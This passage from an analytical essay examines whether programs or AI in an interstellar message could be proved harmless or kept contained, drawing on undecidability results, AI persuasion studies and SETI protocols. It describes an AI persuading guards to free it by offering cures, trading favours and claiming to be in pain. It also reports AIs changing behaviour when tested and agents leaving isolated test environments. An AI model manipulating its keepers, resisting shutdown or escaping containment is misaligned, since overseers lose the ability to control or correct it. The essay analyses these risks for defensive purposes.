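Recipients could treat the blueprint as a hint and build their own version from principles they understand. People who worked out that an air conditioner cools by letting a liquid evaporate could replace the mysterious gas with ammonia, which is poisonous but familiar. They would also find out which parts of the original they couldn't explain and leave those out. If the machine then stopped working, they would know to examine the missing parts.

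Building only the designs that people understand would remove many hidden tricks, but reaching that understanding could take decades, and the most valuable designs might depend on principles that nobody could work out. Understanding how a design works also doesn't reveal every side effect. Refrigeration engineers in 1930 understood how their machines cooled, but they didn't know that the new CFC refrigerants would damage the ozone layer.

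A small version is a good test if its behaviour changes gradually with size. In a lump of nuclear fuel, suppose that each neutron produces *k* new ones on average. If *k* is below 1, a single starting neutron leads to a total of

1 + *k* + *k*² + … = 1/(1 − *k*)

neutrons. The total is 2 when *k* is 0.5, 10 when it is 0.9 and 100 when it is 0.99. Physicists who add fuel slowly can see the total climbing and stop before *k* reaches 1, where the reaction sustains itself. But they have to know that they should count neutrons. To anyone else, a small piece of the plutonium in Turchin's recipe would look like a piece of warm metal, and give no hint of what ten kilograms could do.

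Reversibility also needs checking. People can switch off a refrigerator, but they can't collect the gas that has already leaked from millions of them.

### Questioning the source and finding another

People can ask their own AI to explain a design. The explanation might be false, but they can test it by asking the AI to predict the result of an experiment, running the experiment, and asking about anything that doesn't fit. An interstellar message might include a long explanation, and people could test its predictions too. But to ask about a step the sender had left out, they would have to wait decades or centuries for an answer, or run an AI from the message.

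A second reviewer can help if it is independent of the first. If two reviewers each miss a flaw 10 per cent of the time, and their mistakes are unrelated, both will miss it 1 per cent of the time. If they have the same blind spot, both could miss it close to 10 per cent of the time. AIs from different companies may have learned from much of the same text, so agreement between them is weaker evidence than agreement between independent reviewers.

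A single message has no second source to check it against. Cooper notes that best practice requires another observatory to confirm a signal. Confirmation would show that the signal was real, and comparing recordings could show that astronomers had recorded the bits correctly, but neither would show that the sender was honest. A second message from another star would be more useful, although it might be a copy of the first, sent on by an earlier victim. People could ask several of their own AIs to look for faults in an alien design, but they would still have only the sender's account of what it was for.

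Developers can do much more with an AI they built themselves. They can run it thousands of times on slightly different questions, compare it with earlier and weaker versions, give it problems whose answers they already know, and retrain it if it misbehaves. None of these methods is fully reliable. Gibbs (2026), in *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments*, reports Christiano's warning that AIs can notice when people are testing them and already adjust their behaviour in response. Yudkowsky adds that training an AI to avoid thoughts that a detector flags partly teaches it to have bad thoughts that are harder to detect.

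A human-built AI could also be better than a distant alien at deceiving people. It has learned from an enormous amount of human writing, and its developers keep showing it which answers they approve of. The sender of a message has neither advantage, and people could study the message for a century without it adapting to their methods, as long as they didn't run a program from it that could respond to them.

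## Whether a received program can be proved harmless

People who decoded a program from a message could study it for as long as they liked before running it. But a short proof shows that no scanner, including antivirus software, can correctly determine for every program whether running it would do harm. Recipients might still be able to show that a particular program was harmless in a limited, technical sense.

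### Programs that may never stop

The proof starts from the halting problem, the problem of telling whether a program will eventually stop or run forever. This is easy for many programs. *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) gives an example where it is very hard. The program checks the even numbers 4, 6, 8 and so on, and opens a safe only if it finds one that isn't the sum of two primes. Goldbach's conjecture, from 1742, is that no such number exists. Nobody had proved it when Pérez-Acle wrote, so nobody could certify that the safe would stay shut. Running the program for a million steps revealed nothing wrong, but a later step could still open the safe.

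In 1936 Turing proved that no program can solve the halting problem, which is to determine correctly, for every program and input, whether the program stops. Suppose that a program *H* could. Somebody could then write a program *D* that takes a program's text and uses *H* to find out whether that program stops when its input is its own text. *D* then runs forever if *H* answers "stops", and stops if *H* answers "runs forever". When *D* is given its own text, it does the opposite of what *H* answers, so *H* is wrong about *D*. Therefore *H* can't exist.

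The American mathematician Henry Gordon Rice published a much broader result in 1953. Rice's theorem covers properties of what a program outputs for each input. If some programs have such a property and others don't, no program can always tell which ones have it. For example, no program can always tell whether a password checker accepts exactly one password, or whether two programs always give the same answers. Computer scientists call such questions undecidable. The theorem doesn't apply to questions about a program's text, such as whether it is more than a megabyte long.

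### From halting to harm

A perfect harm detector would solve the halting problem, as Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues showed in *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (2016). Their proof goes like this:

1. Suppose that a detector exists which, given any program and any input, always finishes and correctly reports whether running the program would harm people.
2. Take any program *T* and any input *I*. Write a new program that first runs *T* on *I*, sealed off so that this stage can't affect anything outside, and then does something that harms people.
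3. The new program reaches its second stage only if *T* stops, so it harms people exactly when *T* stops on *I*.
4. Give the new program to the detector without running it. The detector's answer reveals whether *T* stops on *I*.
5. This would work for every *T* and *I*, so it would solve the halting problem. Turing proved that nobody can do that, so the detector can't exist.

The title of their paper goes well beyond this. Alfonseca and colleagues call a machine containable only if a control system stops it whenever it would do harm and lets it run otherwise. Somebody who locked the program in a drawer would prevent all the harm but fail the second half of the definition. When the paper came out in a journal in 2021 and the press took it up, researchers at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk replied, in CSER's *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021),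 that the argument doesn't preclude practical work on safety. (Hippke and Learned are about as pessimistic, but mainly because they expect people to let a running AI out.)

Fox (2024), in *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines*, objects that Rice's theorem doesn't settle the matter, because safety can depend on how a program works as well as on what it outputs. A program could write a secret into memory, where anyone watching could read it, then erase it and output exactly what a safe program would. This is a fair point about Rice's theorem, which Alfonseca and colleagues also invoke, but their five-step proof doesn't use it. The proof does require the first stage to be harmless however long it runs. Kang and Kim state this condition explicitly in their own version of the proof.

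Cohen (1984), in *Cure of Computer Viruses*, had already made a similar argument about viruses, which are programs that infect other programs. Given any virus detector, an attacker can write a program that contains a copy of the detector and runs it on the program's own code. The detector is always wrong about this program, because the program does nothing if it is classified as a virus and infects other programs if it is not.

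A distant sender couldn't use Cohen's trick as it stands, because the program has to contain the detector and the sender has never seen ours. But a program that relies on a hard mathematical problem would be nearly as effective. If a program does harm only if Goldbach's conjecture is false, no checker can tell whether it is harmless until somebody settles the conjecture. The sender doesn't need to know anything about the checkers to write such a program.

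A detector can catch any particular virus, for example by looking for "1234567" in its first line, but the attacker can then evade that detector by changing the line to "123456". Cohen didn't conclude that detection was pointless, and Evans (2017), in *On the Impossibility of Virus Detection*, likewise writes that "impossible doesn't mean hopeless". Bergstra and Ponse (2004), in *A Bypass of Cohen's Impossibility Result*, replace Cohen's question with a narrower one about risk, which a program can answer for a large class of behaviours.

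### Proving that one program is safe

These proofs show that no single test can always finish and also sort every program correctly, but they don't show that any particular program is impossible to judge. Alfonseca and colleagues mention Turing machines with five states, whose rule tables have only ten entries. In 2016, people believed that about 40 of these machines would run forever but couldn't prove it. An online group settled all of them in 2024 with a computer-checked proof. Similarly, suppose a program searches for a counterexample to the Riemann hypothesis and does harm only if it finds one. Nobody could have certified it as harmless in October 2026, but anybody can now, because of the Lean proof in November.

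Kang and Kim write the claim that a program *P* is safe as

∀*x* ∀*s* ¬Viol(*P*, *x*, *s*),

which means that for every input *x* and every number of steps *s*, running *P* on *x* for *s* steps breaks no rule. A single failure would refute this, as with any claim of safety, so a defender needs an argument that covers every *x* and *s*.

Such an argument can be short. Suppose that a counter starts at 0, a program repeatedly adds 2 to it, and the program does harm if the counter ever becomes odd. The counter starts even, and adding 2 to an even number gives an even number, so the harm never happens, no matter how long the program runs. A property that is true at the start and remains true after every step is called an invariant. Kang and Kim point out that engineers have used such proofs to verify real software, including an operating system's core and a compiler, which translates programs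 into a form that a processor can run.

Searching for flaws with a better AI cannot replace a proof that the program is harmless. Kang and Kim prove that any rule for when a system should give up searching will make it miss a flaw in infinitely many unsafe programs, however good the system is at guessing which inputs will break a program. If recipients had a very capable AI attack the alien program and it found no flaws, that would be some evidence of safety, but it would mostly show how hard the AI had searched.

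### Refusing what nobody can prove

A checker can reject every dangerous program if it may also reject some safe ones. For example, when users add small programs to the core of the Linux operating system, a verifier accepts only those it can prove safe. Pérez-Acle shows that every reliable checker of this kind rejects some safe programs, including one not much longer than the checker itself. That program looks for proof that the checker has approved it, and does harm only if it finds any. A reliable checker therefore never approves it, so it never does harm.

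Very simple rules can reject many safe programs. Pérez-Acle tried the rule "no forbidden operation anywhere in the program" on all the machines of a certain simple kind. It accepted 72 per cent of the safe machines with three states but only 47 per cent of those with five.

None of this matters much for randomly generated programs. Pérez-Acle generated 2.2 million of them and found that only 1.6 per cent were unsafe. A test that ran each program for 128 steps caught every unsafe one. But the sender of a harmful message would not generate programs at random, and could easily delay the harm until long after people would have stopped testing.

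### Limits on time and memory

The theorem also assumes unlimited time and memory, which no real computer has. If a program must stop within an hour, people can find out what it does in that hour by running it in an enclosure. Pérez-Acle proves that no checker can always get the answer sooner by reading the code. Somebody can write a program that runs the checker on the program's own code and then does the opposite of what the checker predicted, so a checker that answers well before the hour is up will be wrong about that program. Pérez-Acle tested eight checkers against programs written to defeat them, and only the one that simulated the program for the full time was right.

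A limit on memory helps in principle too. A computer with *n* bits of memory can be in at most 2ⁿ different states, so a program running on it must eventually stop or repeat a state. People could list the states it reaches and look for a harmful one. But 300 bits, which is less than 40 bytes, have about 2 × 10⁹⁰ possible states, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. For a megabyte, the number of possible states has about 2.4 million digits.

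In *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024) argue that developers should build AI that always halts and assemble it from parts already proved safe. A typical neural network does a fixed amount of arithmetic for each answer, so it does halt. Checking all of its possible inputs would usually take far too long, so Melo and colleagues instead suggest adding a second program, the judge, which examines each output and replaces any it rejects with a harmless default.

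Recipients didn't build the alien program, so they can't choose its parts, but they could filter its output. The guarantee has two weaknesses. Melo and colleagues assume that somebody has already written a judge that can correctly identify acceptable outputs. Also, if the program runs in a loop and acts on its own earlier outputs, as AI agents do, the whole system may never halt, and the judge would have approved each output separately, but not their combined effect.

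### The strongest reading of the limits

In *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, Gumbau Mezquita (2026) concludes that nobody can give a truly general AI a lasting certificate of safety. He argues that no checker can at once pass every safe program, reject every unsafe one, and finish in a reasonable time. Restricting the AI to finite machines doesn't solve the problem, because certifying a property for every possible finite machine is also undecidable. Gumbau Mezquita accepts that people can in principle check one fixed, finite system. But if an AI rewrites itself, no algorithm can always tell in advance whether the next version will still be safe. A second AI supervising the first would also need supervision.

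These papers disagree less than their titles suggest, since they start from different assumptions.

| Work | Programs considered | What counts as harm | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alfonseca and colleagues | All programs, with unlimited memory | An action that harms people, which they assume a program can take | No detector is right about every program |
| Kang and Kim | All programs, and real computers in practice | Breaking a written rule | Passing tests doesn't prove safety, but a proof can |
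| Pérez-Acle | All programs, with or without a time limit | Performing one forbidden operation | A reliable checker must turn away some safe programs, or take about as long as running them |
| Melo and colleagues | Programs built to halt | An output that the judge rejects | Checking is possible but often infeasible |
| Gumbau Mezquita | General AI that can rewrite itself | Lacking any chosen safety property that some programs have | No checker is infallible, complete and fast |

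The recipients of a message could work within most of the limits that Gumbau Mezquita describes. They would have to consider only one program and one emulator, not every possible machine, and they could accept an incomplete test by refusing to run anything they couldn't prove safe. Self-modification is a bigger problem, since a seed AI is supposed to rewrite itself. But a proof about the emulator would cover every later version of the program. If the emulator correctly implements a machine with no instruction for using a network, the program can't give itself one by changing its own code. A proof about the program's goals would be much more fragile, because a later version might have different goals.

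### A program that comes with a proof

A sender could attach a proof that the program is safe, an arrangement computer scientists call proof-carrying code. The sender would do the hard work of finding the proof, and the recipients would only have to check it. They wouldn't need to trust the sender, because a sound checker would reject a false proof.

For this to work, the recipients would have to supply nearly everything except the proof. They would write the emulator and the checker, and state in their own formal language what the program must never do. They would also have to choose the axioms, the assumptions from which the proof starts, and should not accept new ones from the sender. A contradiction among the axioms would make even a false claim of safety provable. Kurt Gödel proved in 1931 that a consistent system of axioms rich enough for ordinary arithmetic can't prove its own consistency,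 so recipients could never completely rule out a hidden contradiction. But, as Kang and Kim note, they could use axioms that mathematicians have studied for a century.

The sender wouldn't know what the recipients wanted to rule out, but could include proofs of several properties likely to matter to them. For example, the proofs might show that the program stops within a billion steps, uses no more than a megabyte of memory, and outputs only a picture 1,000 dots square. Recipients would still have to translate these proofs into their own system. If none of the proofs covered what worried them, they could look for one themselves.

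The length of the proof would be a problem for any ambitious program. The engineers who verified seL4, a small operating system core, wrote about 200,000 lines of proof for fewer than 10,000 lines of code. If an alien program needed proof in the same proportion, including it would lengthen a one-year transmission to more than 20 years. Gumbau Mezquita adds that a system that requires proofs has to reject safe actions whose proofs are too complex. Proof-carrying code therefore looks most promising for small programs with narrow jobs, rather than for a seed AI.

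### Nobody has a formal definition of harm

All of this concerns precisely stated rules, and nobody knows how to state "do no harm" precisely. Alfonseca and colleagues assume that an operation called HarmHumans exists. Pérez-Acle states that the forbidden operation is a specified event, not a model of harm. Even the narrower idea of a virus is hard to define. Cohen points out that a compiler that compiles a new version of itself counts as a virus under the definition in the proof, although it may be legitimate.

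Fox quotes the philosopher Derek Leben, who asks whether insulting people, lying to them or trespassing on their property counts as harm. Leben also asks how likely a harm has to be before it counts. Almost any action could lead to harm, so a machine that had to avoid every possible harm could do almost nothing.

A program's effects also depend on who sees its output. Suppose recipients have proved that a program will only print 1,000 letters and then stop. The letters could be a gene sequence that means nothing to an astronomer but that a virologist might be able to use as instructions. They could also be a false warning, or a promise that persuades somebody to run the next program. To prove the output harmless, the recipients would need a formal description of how people would react to it, and no proof could establish that this description was accurate.

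A technical proof would still be useful. If recipients knew that a program could only draw a picture, they could stop worrying about harm to their computers and concentrate on how the picture might affect the people who see it.

### Compressed messages and simple decoders

Recipients might have to deal with a program even if the message seemed to contain only pictures, because compressed data must be decoded before anyone can see what it shows. Nobody could decode a large message by hand, since even a billion instructions, at one a second, would take nearly 32 years.

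A sender could have an innocent reason for making the decoder complicated. The first million digits of π look random, so an ordinary compression program can save little beyond storing each digit in fewer bits, but a program of a few hundred characters can calculate all of them. In general, the shortest description of some data is the shortest program that prints it. A sender using a slow channel would therefore have reason to send programs instead of data, and the recipients would have to run them to get the data.

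The danger is much smaller if the recipients write the decoder themselves, from rules simple enough for anyone to check. Suppose that each byte of a black-and-white picture describes a run of dots of the same colour. One bit gives the colour and the other seven give the length, from 1 to 128. A message of 1,000 bytes can then produce at most 128,000 dots. The decoder can reserve enough memory for them before it starts, and it stops after handling 1,000 bytes. A programming student could easily prove that no choice of bytes can make it do anything except draw black or white dots.

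Publishing the rules would help too, because several groups could write their own decoders and compare the results. The limit on size is important even though a decoder of this kind can't run arbitrary programs. For example, a file called 42.zip takes up about 42 kilobytes but expands to 4.5 petabytes if software keeps unpacking the files inside it.

Cohen listed systems "without general interpretation of information" among the few that might be protected from viruses, but thought they had little practical use. He was right about most computers, since people buy them to run all sorts of programs, but the first computer to decode an interstellar message needs to do only one job.

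Simple formats take longer to send because they don't compress the data as well. Even at Turchin's slow rate, an uncompressed photograph could be received within weeks, a short time compared with the signal's journey of decades or centuries. A large archive would take years, so senders have more reason to compress larger messages. For transmissions from Earth, Hippke and Learned recommend sending no code at all, only plain text, images and music in simple formats that can be read without an advanced computer. If an alien sender had followed similar advice for part of a message, the recipients could decode that part first, then decide whether to run alien code to decode the rest.

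## Whether a running alien program could be kept isolated

People who couldn't prove an alien program harmless might still run it on a computer with no connection to anything else. Hippke and Learned argue that nobody should rely on this isolation. Even typeset text can be code, so they expect a complex message to need a computer. They argue that an AI running on that computer would escape whatever safety devices surrounded it.

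### A box on the Moon

In one example, the message opens with a friendly greeting and offers a galactic library in the form of an AI, which will learn the recipients' language and answer their questions. Only a small group within one government has the message. The group keeps it secret and builds a computer in a box on the Moon to run the AI, with fusion bombs that can be set off remotely at any time.

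The researchers have to talk to the AI to gain anything from running it. It might offer something valuable, such as a cure for cancer, and ask for a small favour in return, perhaps 10 per cent more computing capacity. Accepting seems rational, but it starts a trade with no clear limit. If the cure turns out to be plans for microscopic robots that nobody understands, the researchers must decide whether to build and release them.

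The AI can also appeal to individuals. It might offer to save a guard's daughter, who is dying of cancer, in return for something small. It might say that faults in the box are causing it incredible pain, which would make people wonder whether keeping it there is ethical. The staff have their own feelings about this, and somebody eventually tells the public. Some people then want the AI released for religious or philosophical reasons, a cult may form, and a majority may come to agree. Hippke and Learned doubt that a democratic government could resist most of its own people, and they expect any dictatorship to fall in the end. They conclude that the AI will eventually be free, so a recipient who wanted to avoid all risk would have to destroy a complex message. Hippke and Learned nevertheless favour reading one.

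Hippke and Learned's argument here concerns human behavior and is not a theorem, although their title uses the word "impossible." It doesn't depend on the proof that harm is undecidable, and each step describes something people might do but don't have to. To support the claim that even well-designed boxes are useless, they cite works from 2012 and 2016, which predate the large experiments on how well AI persuades people.

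Keeping the program on the Moon, with bombs ready to destroy it, also helps less than it seems to. Distance would keep the program away from other machines, but its messages would reach Earth in 1.3 seconds. The bombs are useful only if somebody decides to set them off, and the program may have been talking to the people who decide. A timer that destroyed the box after 30 days, and that nobody could reset, would leave them no decision to make.

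An alien program might also escape without persuading anyone. Garrett told Cooper that people might be able to study a download in quarantine, but that if it came from a very advanced civilization, there would probably always be a risk of outside connections. The Euronews article *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that AI agents built by people left isolated test environments that year.

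### How a small chance adds up

Hippke and Learned reason that if the chance of escape in any single period is above zero, the AI will get out at some point. If the chance is *p* every year, and the years are independent, the probability that it has escaped within *t* years is

1 − (1 − *p*)ᵗ.

If the chance that isolation fails is 1 per cent a year, the cumulative chance is about 10 per cent after a decade and 63 per cent after a century, and it keeps rising toward certainty.

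But the conclusion doesn't follow if *p* can fall. *Nuclear war as a global catastrophic risk* makes the same argument about nuclear war and includes the missing condition, that the yearly likelihood must not decrease. Oman Observer's *Is nuclear war inevitable?* (2022) quotes a calculation by Richard Garwin, who designed the first hydrogen bomb, for a case where it does. If the chance of war is 1 per cent this year, and people cut it each year to 80 per cent of what it was the year before, the total for all time is about

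0.01 × (1 + 0.8 + 0.8² + …) = 0.01/(1 − 0.8) = 5 per cent.

But if the yearly chance of escape falls too slowly, escape is still certain eventually. This would happen if the chance were 1 per cent in the first year, 1/2 per cent in the second, 1/3 per cent in the third and so on, because the sum of these chances grows without limit.

| Chance of escape in each year | Within 10 years | Within 100 years | Ever |
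|---|---|---|---|
| Always 1% | 10% | 63% | 100% |
| 1% divided by the number of the year | 3% | 5% | 100% |
| 1%, then 80% of the previous year's chance | 4% | 5% | 5% |

The last two rows are almost the same for the first century, so knowing that a program will eventually escape does little to help estimate the risk to anyone now alive. In the middle row, the total is only about 13 per cent after a million years.

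The chance of the program escaping could rise or fall over time. The keepers could repair weaknesses as they found them, but the program would be learning about the keepers, who might grow careless. In Hippke and Learned's story the chance rises, because each favour the keepers grant the program makes the next one easier to grant.

A record of successful containment wouldn't settle whether an alien program could be kept isolated. Martin Hellman, a cryptographer who has studied the risk of nuclear war, compares 66 years without one to 66 coin tosses that all came up tails, and notes that the chance of heads is still hard to estimate. Even if the chance of nuclear war were 4.4 per cent a year, there would be a 5 per cent probability of getting through 66 years without one. For a program that had been contained for only ten years, the same calculation gives a yearly chance of escape of 26 per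 cent. A program that was waiting for a better opportunity to escape would also leave the same record as a harmless one.

The recipients can keep *t* small by ending the experiment. If the risk is a steady 1 per cent a year, running the program for a week carries a risk of about 0.02 per cent. But the first week might be unusually dangerous, and if the program produced a cure for one disease, people would want to run it again.

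The formula also covers only one box, and the risk would grow if more groups ran one. Hippke and Learned avoid this problem by assuming that only one secretive group has the message. They accept that containment is impossible if the signal repeats and even amateurs can receive it.

### The price of letting it say less

The keepers could restrict the program to yes-or-no answers. Ten answers would be enough to pick one drug from a list of 1,024 that chemists already knew how to make. The program couldn't add a drug of its own design, but it could pick the worst one on the list, so people would still have to test its choice. At one answer a minute, however, receiving a one-gigabyte library would take about 15,000 years, so a limit this tight would give up most of what people had hoped to gain.

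They could also let the program print one long answer and never reply to it. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) compared conversations with AI models to 200-word messages written by the same models. The conversations were 41 per cent more persuasive with one model and 52 per cent more with another, so the messages had roughly two-thirds of the conversations' effect. An alien program would probably be less persuasive, since it wouldn't have learned from human writing as those models had.

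### How well AI persuades people

The same experiments measured how much a conversation can change someone's opinion. Nearly 77,000 British adults talked to one of 19 models about one of 707 political issues, for nine minutes on average, and rated their agreement with a political statement before and after. The most persuasive model moved opinions by almost 12 points out of 100, compared with a control group. In a follow-up a month later, between 36 and 42 per cent of one model's effect remained. Giving the models personal information about the participants added only about half a point on average, which is mildly reassuring about the guard. But that information was mostly details such as age and politics, and an AI that knew the guard's daughter was dying would have much more to use.

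In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared how well AI and skilled people changed opinions in 18,978 conversations. The debaters included four world champions, who had weeks to prepare and could win £1,000. AI moved opinions 4.6 points further than the debaters did, and 5.9 points further than professional canvassers. AI's replies were nearly 300 words long and almost instant, while the debaters wrote about 54 words in a minute and a half. When the researchers held AI to roughly that length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had been practising against it. Limiting the length and speed of a program's replies may therefore make it less persuasive as well as less useful.

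When the researchers contacted the participants again five to ten months later, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. A similar decline would do little to keep an alien program isolated, because a guard would have to be persuaded only once to release it, and changing their mind later wouldn't undo the release.

Changing someone's opinion is also different from getting them to act. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) had AI ask people to sign real petitions with their names and email addresses. Across two experiments with 14,779 people, it raised the share who signed by 12.8 and 19.7 percentage points. The approaches that changed opinions most did not win the most signatures, and the effect on signing was concentrated among people who already sympathised with the cause. If the same is true of people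 guarding an alien AI, it could most easily persuade those already inclined to think it should be released.

How much AI persuades people also varies with the subject. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) tested seven models on 19,145 people. Conversations with AI raised support for one immigration policy by 20 percentage points, compared with 13.5 for a campaign video. Presidential preferences seem harder to shift. *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion* (Bailey and Torres, 2025) describes an experiment in which about six minutes with a chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points toward Harris. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026), a study of 10,101 people, found that AI changed beliefs most in finance and least in health.

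None of these numbers can be used as *p*. The guards would probably be harder to persuade than the participants, who were paid to talk, had little at stake and had no orders to resist. Signing a petition is also a far smaller step than releasing something that might kill everyone. But no model in these experiments could offer a cure for cancer, and none was the vastly superior intelligence that Hippke and Learned have in mind. The evidence makes their story more plausible than it was in 2018, but it doesn't show that the guards would always be persuaded.

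### Nightly conversations and public pressure

*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) reports the experiment closest to the guard's situation. For four weeks, 2,028 British adults talked to an AI for five to ten minutes every weekday, while 1,506 others talked to one only once. Some versions of the AI were warm and tried to build a relationship, and others were cold and formal.

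At first, people found the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones, but the gap fell to 4 points by the twentieth session. Yet people who used the warm versions rated themselves 6 points sadder, out of 100, when conversations ended. They were also about 5 points more inclined to believe that AI is really conscious, an effect that didn't appear after a single conversation. That belief could make guards more likely to sympathize with an AI that says it is in pain. Changing the guards often would limit such attachments, but it would also give the program more people to try to persuade.

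Users have already campaigned publicly to keep an AI running. In August 2025, OpenAI removed its model GPT-4o from ChatGPT, then restored it after users objected. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026) analysed 61,846 posts from the campaign. According to *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026), some users depended on the model for their work, while others saw it as a unique companion and grieved for it. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) reports one researcher's warning that a model tuned to people's emotions can lead them to oppose its retirement.

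OpenAI still retired the model in February 2026, so the campaign won only a six-month delay. This counts against the idea that public pressure must eventually succeed. But OpenAI had newer models to offer, and a government withholding the only source of a cancer cure would face much greater pressure.

### How it differs from containing an AI built on Earth

Developers who want to contain their own AI know how they trained it, and can often trace a change in its behaviour to a change in training. Hackenburg and colleagues compared two versions of GPT-4o that were thought to be the same size. The March 2025 version was 3.5 points more persuasive than the August 2024 version. They attributed the gap to differences in later training. Developers can also go back to an older version. Wu recounts that OpenAI did so in April 2025, after an update made GPT-4o too flattering.

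The recipients of an alien program would have only the finished product. They wouldn't know what its makers had rewarded or tried to remove, and they would have no earlier version to study.

People also couldn't reliably adjust an alien program's goals. Kirk and colleagues made their AI warmer or colder by changing its internal calculations directly, but they had over 10,000 training prompts and knew what warmth looks like in English. People could change the numbers in an alien program too, but they would have no examples of its good and bad behaviour, and they couldn't tell whether they had changed its goals or only its statements about them.

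The recipients would have some advantages over the program. They could wipe the computer and start again, which would erase everything the program had learned about people, and they would still have their notes.

The recipients could also decline to run the program. Companies that build AI want to use it, and competitors and customers push them to continue, but nobody would depend on an alien program that had never run. While it stayed in storage, it would have no chance of persuading anyone to release it. Refusing to run it would become much harder once it had provided one cure and patients were waiting for another.

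## Proposed quarantine procedures and what the current SETI principles say

Anyone who received a message containing a program would have to decide within days who could copy it and what they could do with it. Carrigan argued more than 20 years ago that people should settle this before any real signal arrives, and wanted SETI researchers to hold a workshop with outside experts on computers and languages. Other writers have since proposed stricter measures, including suspending the search. The principles the International Academy of Astronautics adopted in 2026 contain none of these measures.

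### Isolated computers

*Keeping watch for interstellar viruses* reports that Carrigan suggested a quarantine protocol for interstellar signals, like the one scientists had discussed for soil from Mars. *The Ultimate Hacker* cites a 1997 American task group that advised treating Martian samples as hazardous until tests showed otherwise. NASA had taken similar precautions in 1969, when it isolated the Apollo 11 astronauts for about three weeks and sent their Moon rocks to a sealed laboratory.

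For a message, the equivalent is a computer with no network connection. Leech explains that Carrigan's quarantine is meant to keep received bits from running as code. If an exploit worked anyway, it could take over that computer but could not spread to others. The quarantine protects much less against plans for a machine or dangerous knowledge, because people who read them can remember them and share them outside.

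Carrigan proposed relaxing the rules for small messages. He thought a beacon that repeated less than 100 kilobytes every ten seconds or so would need few precautions, but that the size of a larger message could conceal its purpose. The limit is a reasonable guide to how much people can inspect, since 100 kilobytes of English is about 17,000 words, which one person can read in an afternoon. It is a worse guide to how dangerous a message is. All of CosmicOS, including its primer and simulated circuits, takes up 76 kilobytes, and the attack program that Leech imagined needed only 800 bytes. A small message can also direct people to a bigger one.

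SC Media reported that Carrigan also wanted ways to "denature" signals. Heat can make a soil sample safe even if nobody knows which germs are in it, because it destroys nearly all of them. Data has no equivalent treatment, because changing enough bits to disable an unknown program would also ruin the rest of the message. Pictures are a partial exception, because someone could print a picture and photograph the print, which would keep the visible image and lose most of whatever might be hidden in the file.

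The comparison with Moon rocks also fails for a more basic reason, which is that NASA owned all the rocks it brought back, whereas a radio signal reaches half the Earth at once. A reader of Centauri Dreams argued in 2006 that a program on an isolated machine poses little direct threat, but that people all over the world would soon run it if the signal were public. The reader added that kind senders would probably foresee this and keep their messages simple. If so, recipients would lose little by refusing complicated messages, but this relies on a guess about how aliens think.

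### Review, paper and destruction

The 2022 online essay that reviewed this literature suggested a modest safeguard, which is to have someone examine a candidate signal before it is made public. A review would give the reviewers time and limit how many people could run a program while they work, but it wouldn't block any route to harm by itself. Unlike an isolated computer, it could also help against dangerous knowledge, because the reviewers could withhold it, although they could judge only what they had decoded.

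Hippke and Learned propose that people read simple messages on paper. Their example is a puzzle that an astronomer published in 2017, a string of 1,902,341 bits. That number is 7 × 359 × 757, which suggests seven pictures of 359 by 757 dots, each small enough to print on one sheet. Paper can't run a program, so this stops exploits and alien software, as long as the computer sending the dots to the printer accepts only a simple, fixed format. It doesn't stop anyone from building what the pictures show or believing any promises they seem to contain.

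For a message too complex to print, the only option proposed as risk-free is to destroy it. That would prevent the message from doing harm only if the signal had arrived once, at one place.

### Turchin's four layers

Turchin proposed the most elaborate rules, as additions to the SETI protocol. The first layer is secrecy, which works against all four routes because people can't misuse a message they don't have. Only the discoverers and a small group of trustees would know exactly where the signal came from, and nobody would publish the full message, give it to other institutions or store it on a computer connected to the internet.

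The second layer forbids anyone to run a program from a message, build a mechanism it describes or follow any instructions in it. These rules target Trojan-horse messages, and they would still make sense if the whole world had a copy. But the ban on following instructions is too broad. A primer is a set of instructions for reading the rest of the message, so a strict reading of the rule would forbid even arranging the bits into a picture. None of the three bans would stop an exploit or keep people from learning something dangerous.

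If a dangerous message became known anyway, the third layer would be an international agreement not to download it again, post it or own equipment that could receive it. A special satellite would jam the signal. One satellite can't cover the whole Earth, so several would be necessary, and their transmissions would reveal which frequency to listen to. Arrays of dishes can also cancel some of the jamming from a known direction. The ban on equipment might have to cover ordinary satellite dishes.

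The fourth layer, which Turchin considers the best protection, is to postpone SETI until people have their own advanced AI, which could screen messages as antivirus software screens files, or at least until they understand AI better. The alternative is to concentrate all SETI research in one centre. A pause would block every route unless someone found a signal by accident, but in Turchin's own scenario, astronomers doing other work could notice the beacon. Alexander Panov, a physicist, told Turchin that a pause wouldn't work and that a single international programme would have a better chance of enforcing strict rules. Turchin also thinks a pause is unlikely, because so many independent groups want to search, and admits that a human-built AI might fall victim to a much older alien one.

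### The 2026 declaration, article by article

The International Academy of Astronautics' current declaration of SETI principles is dated 1 June 2026 and replaced a 2010 version, which had updated the 1989 original. All three favour openness. Under the 1989 text, discoverers would share their recordings with other scientists for analysis and announce a confirmed detection "promptly, openly, and widely". The 2010 text also called for a full and open report, including any information found in the signal.

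Under Article 1 of the new version, discoverers should check a candidate signal with other investigators, ideally at several facilities run by more than one organisation. Article 2 lets them keep this work private until they confirm the discovery, so a quarantine could legitimately operate until then. Under Article 3, they should then promptly report the confirmed detection in full to the public, other scientists and the Secretary-General of the United Nations. A peer-reviewed report should include the underlying data and "any detected information content". Peer review usually takes weeks or months, so the content might be published after the announcement. But Article 3 makes no exception for content that looks dangerous.

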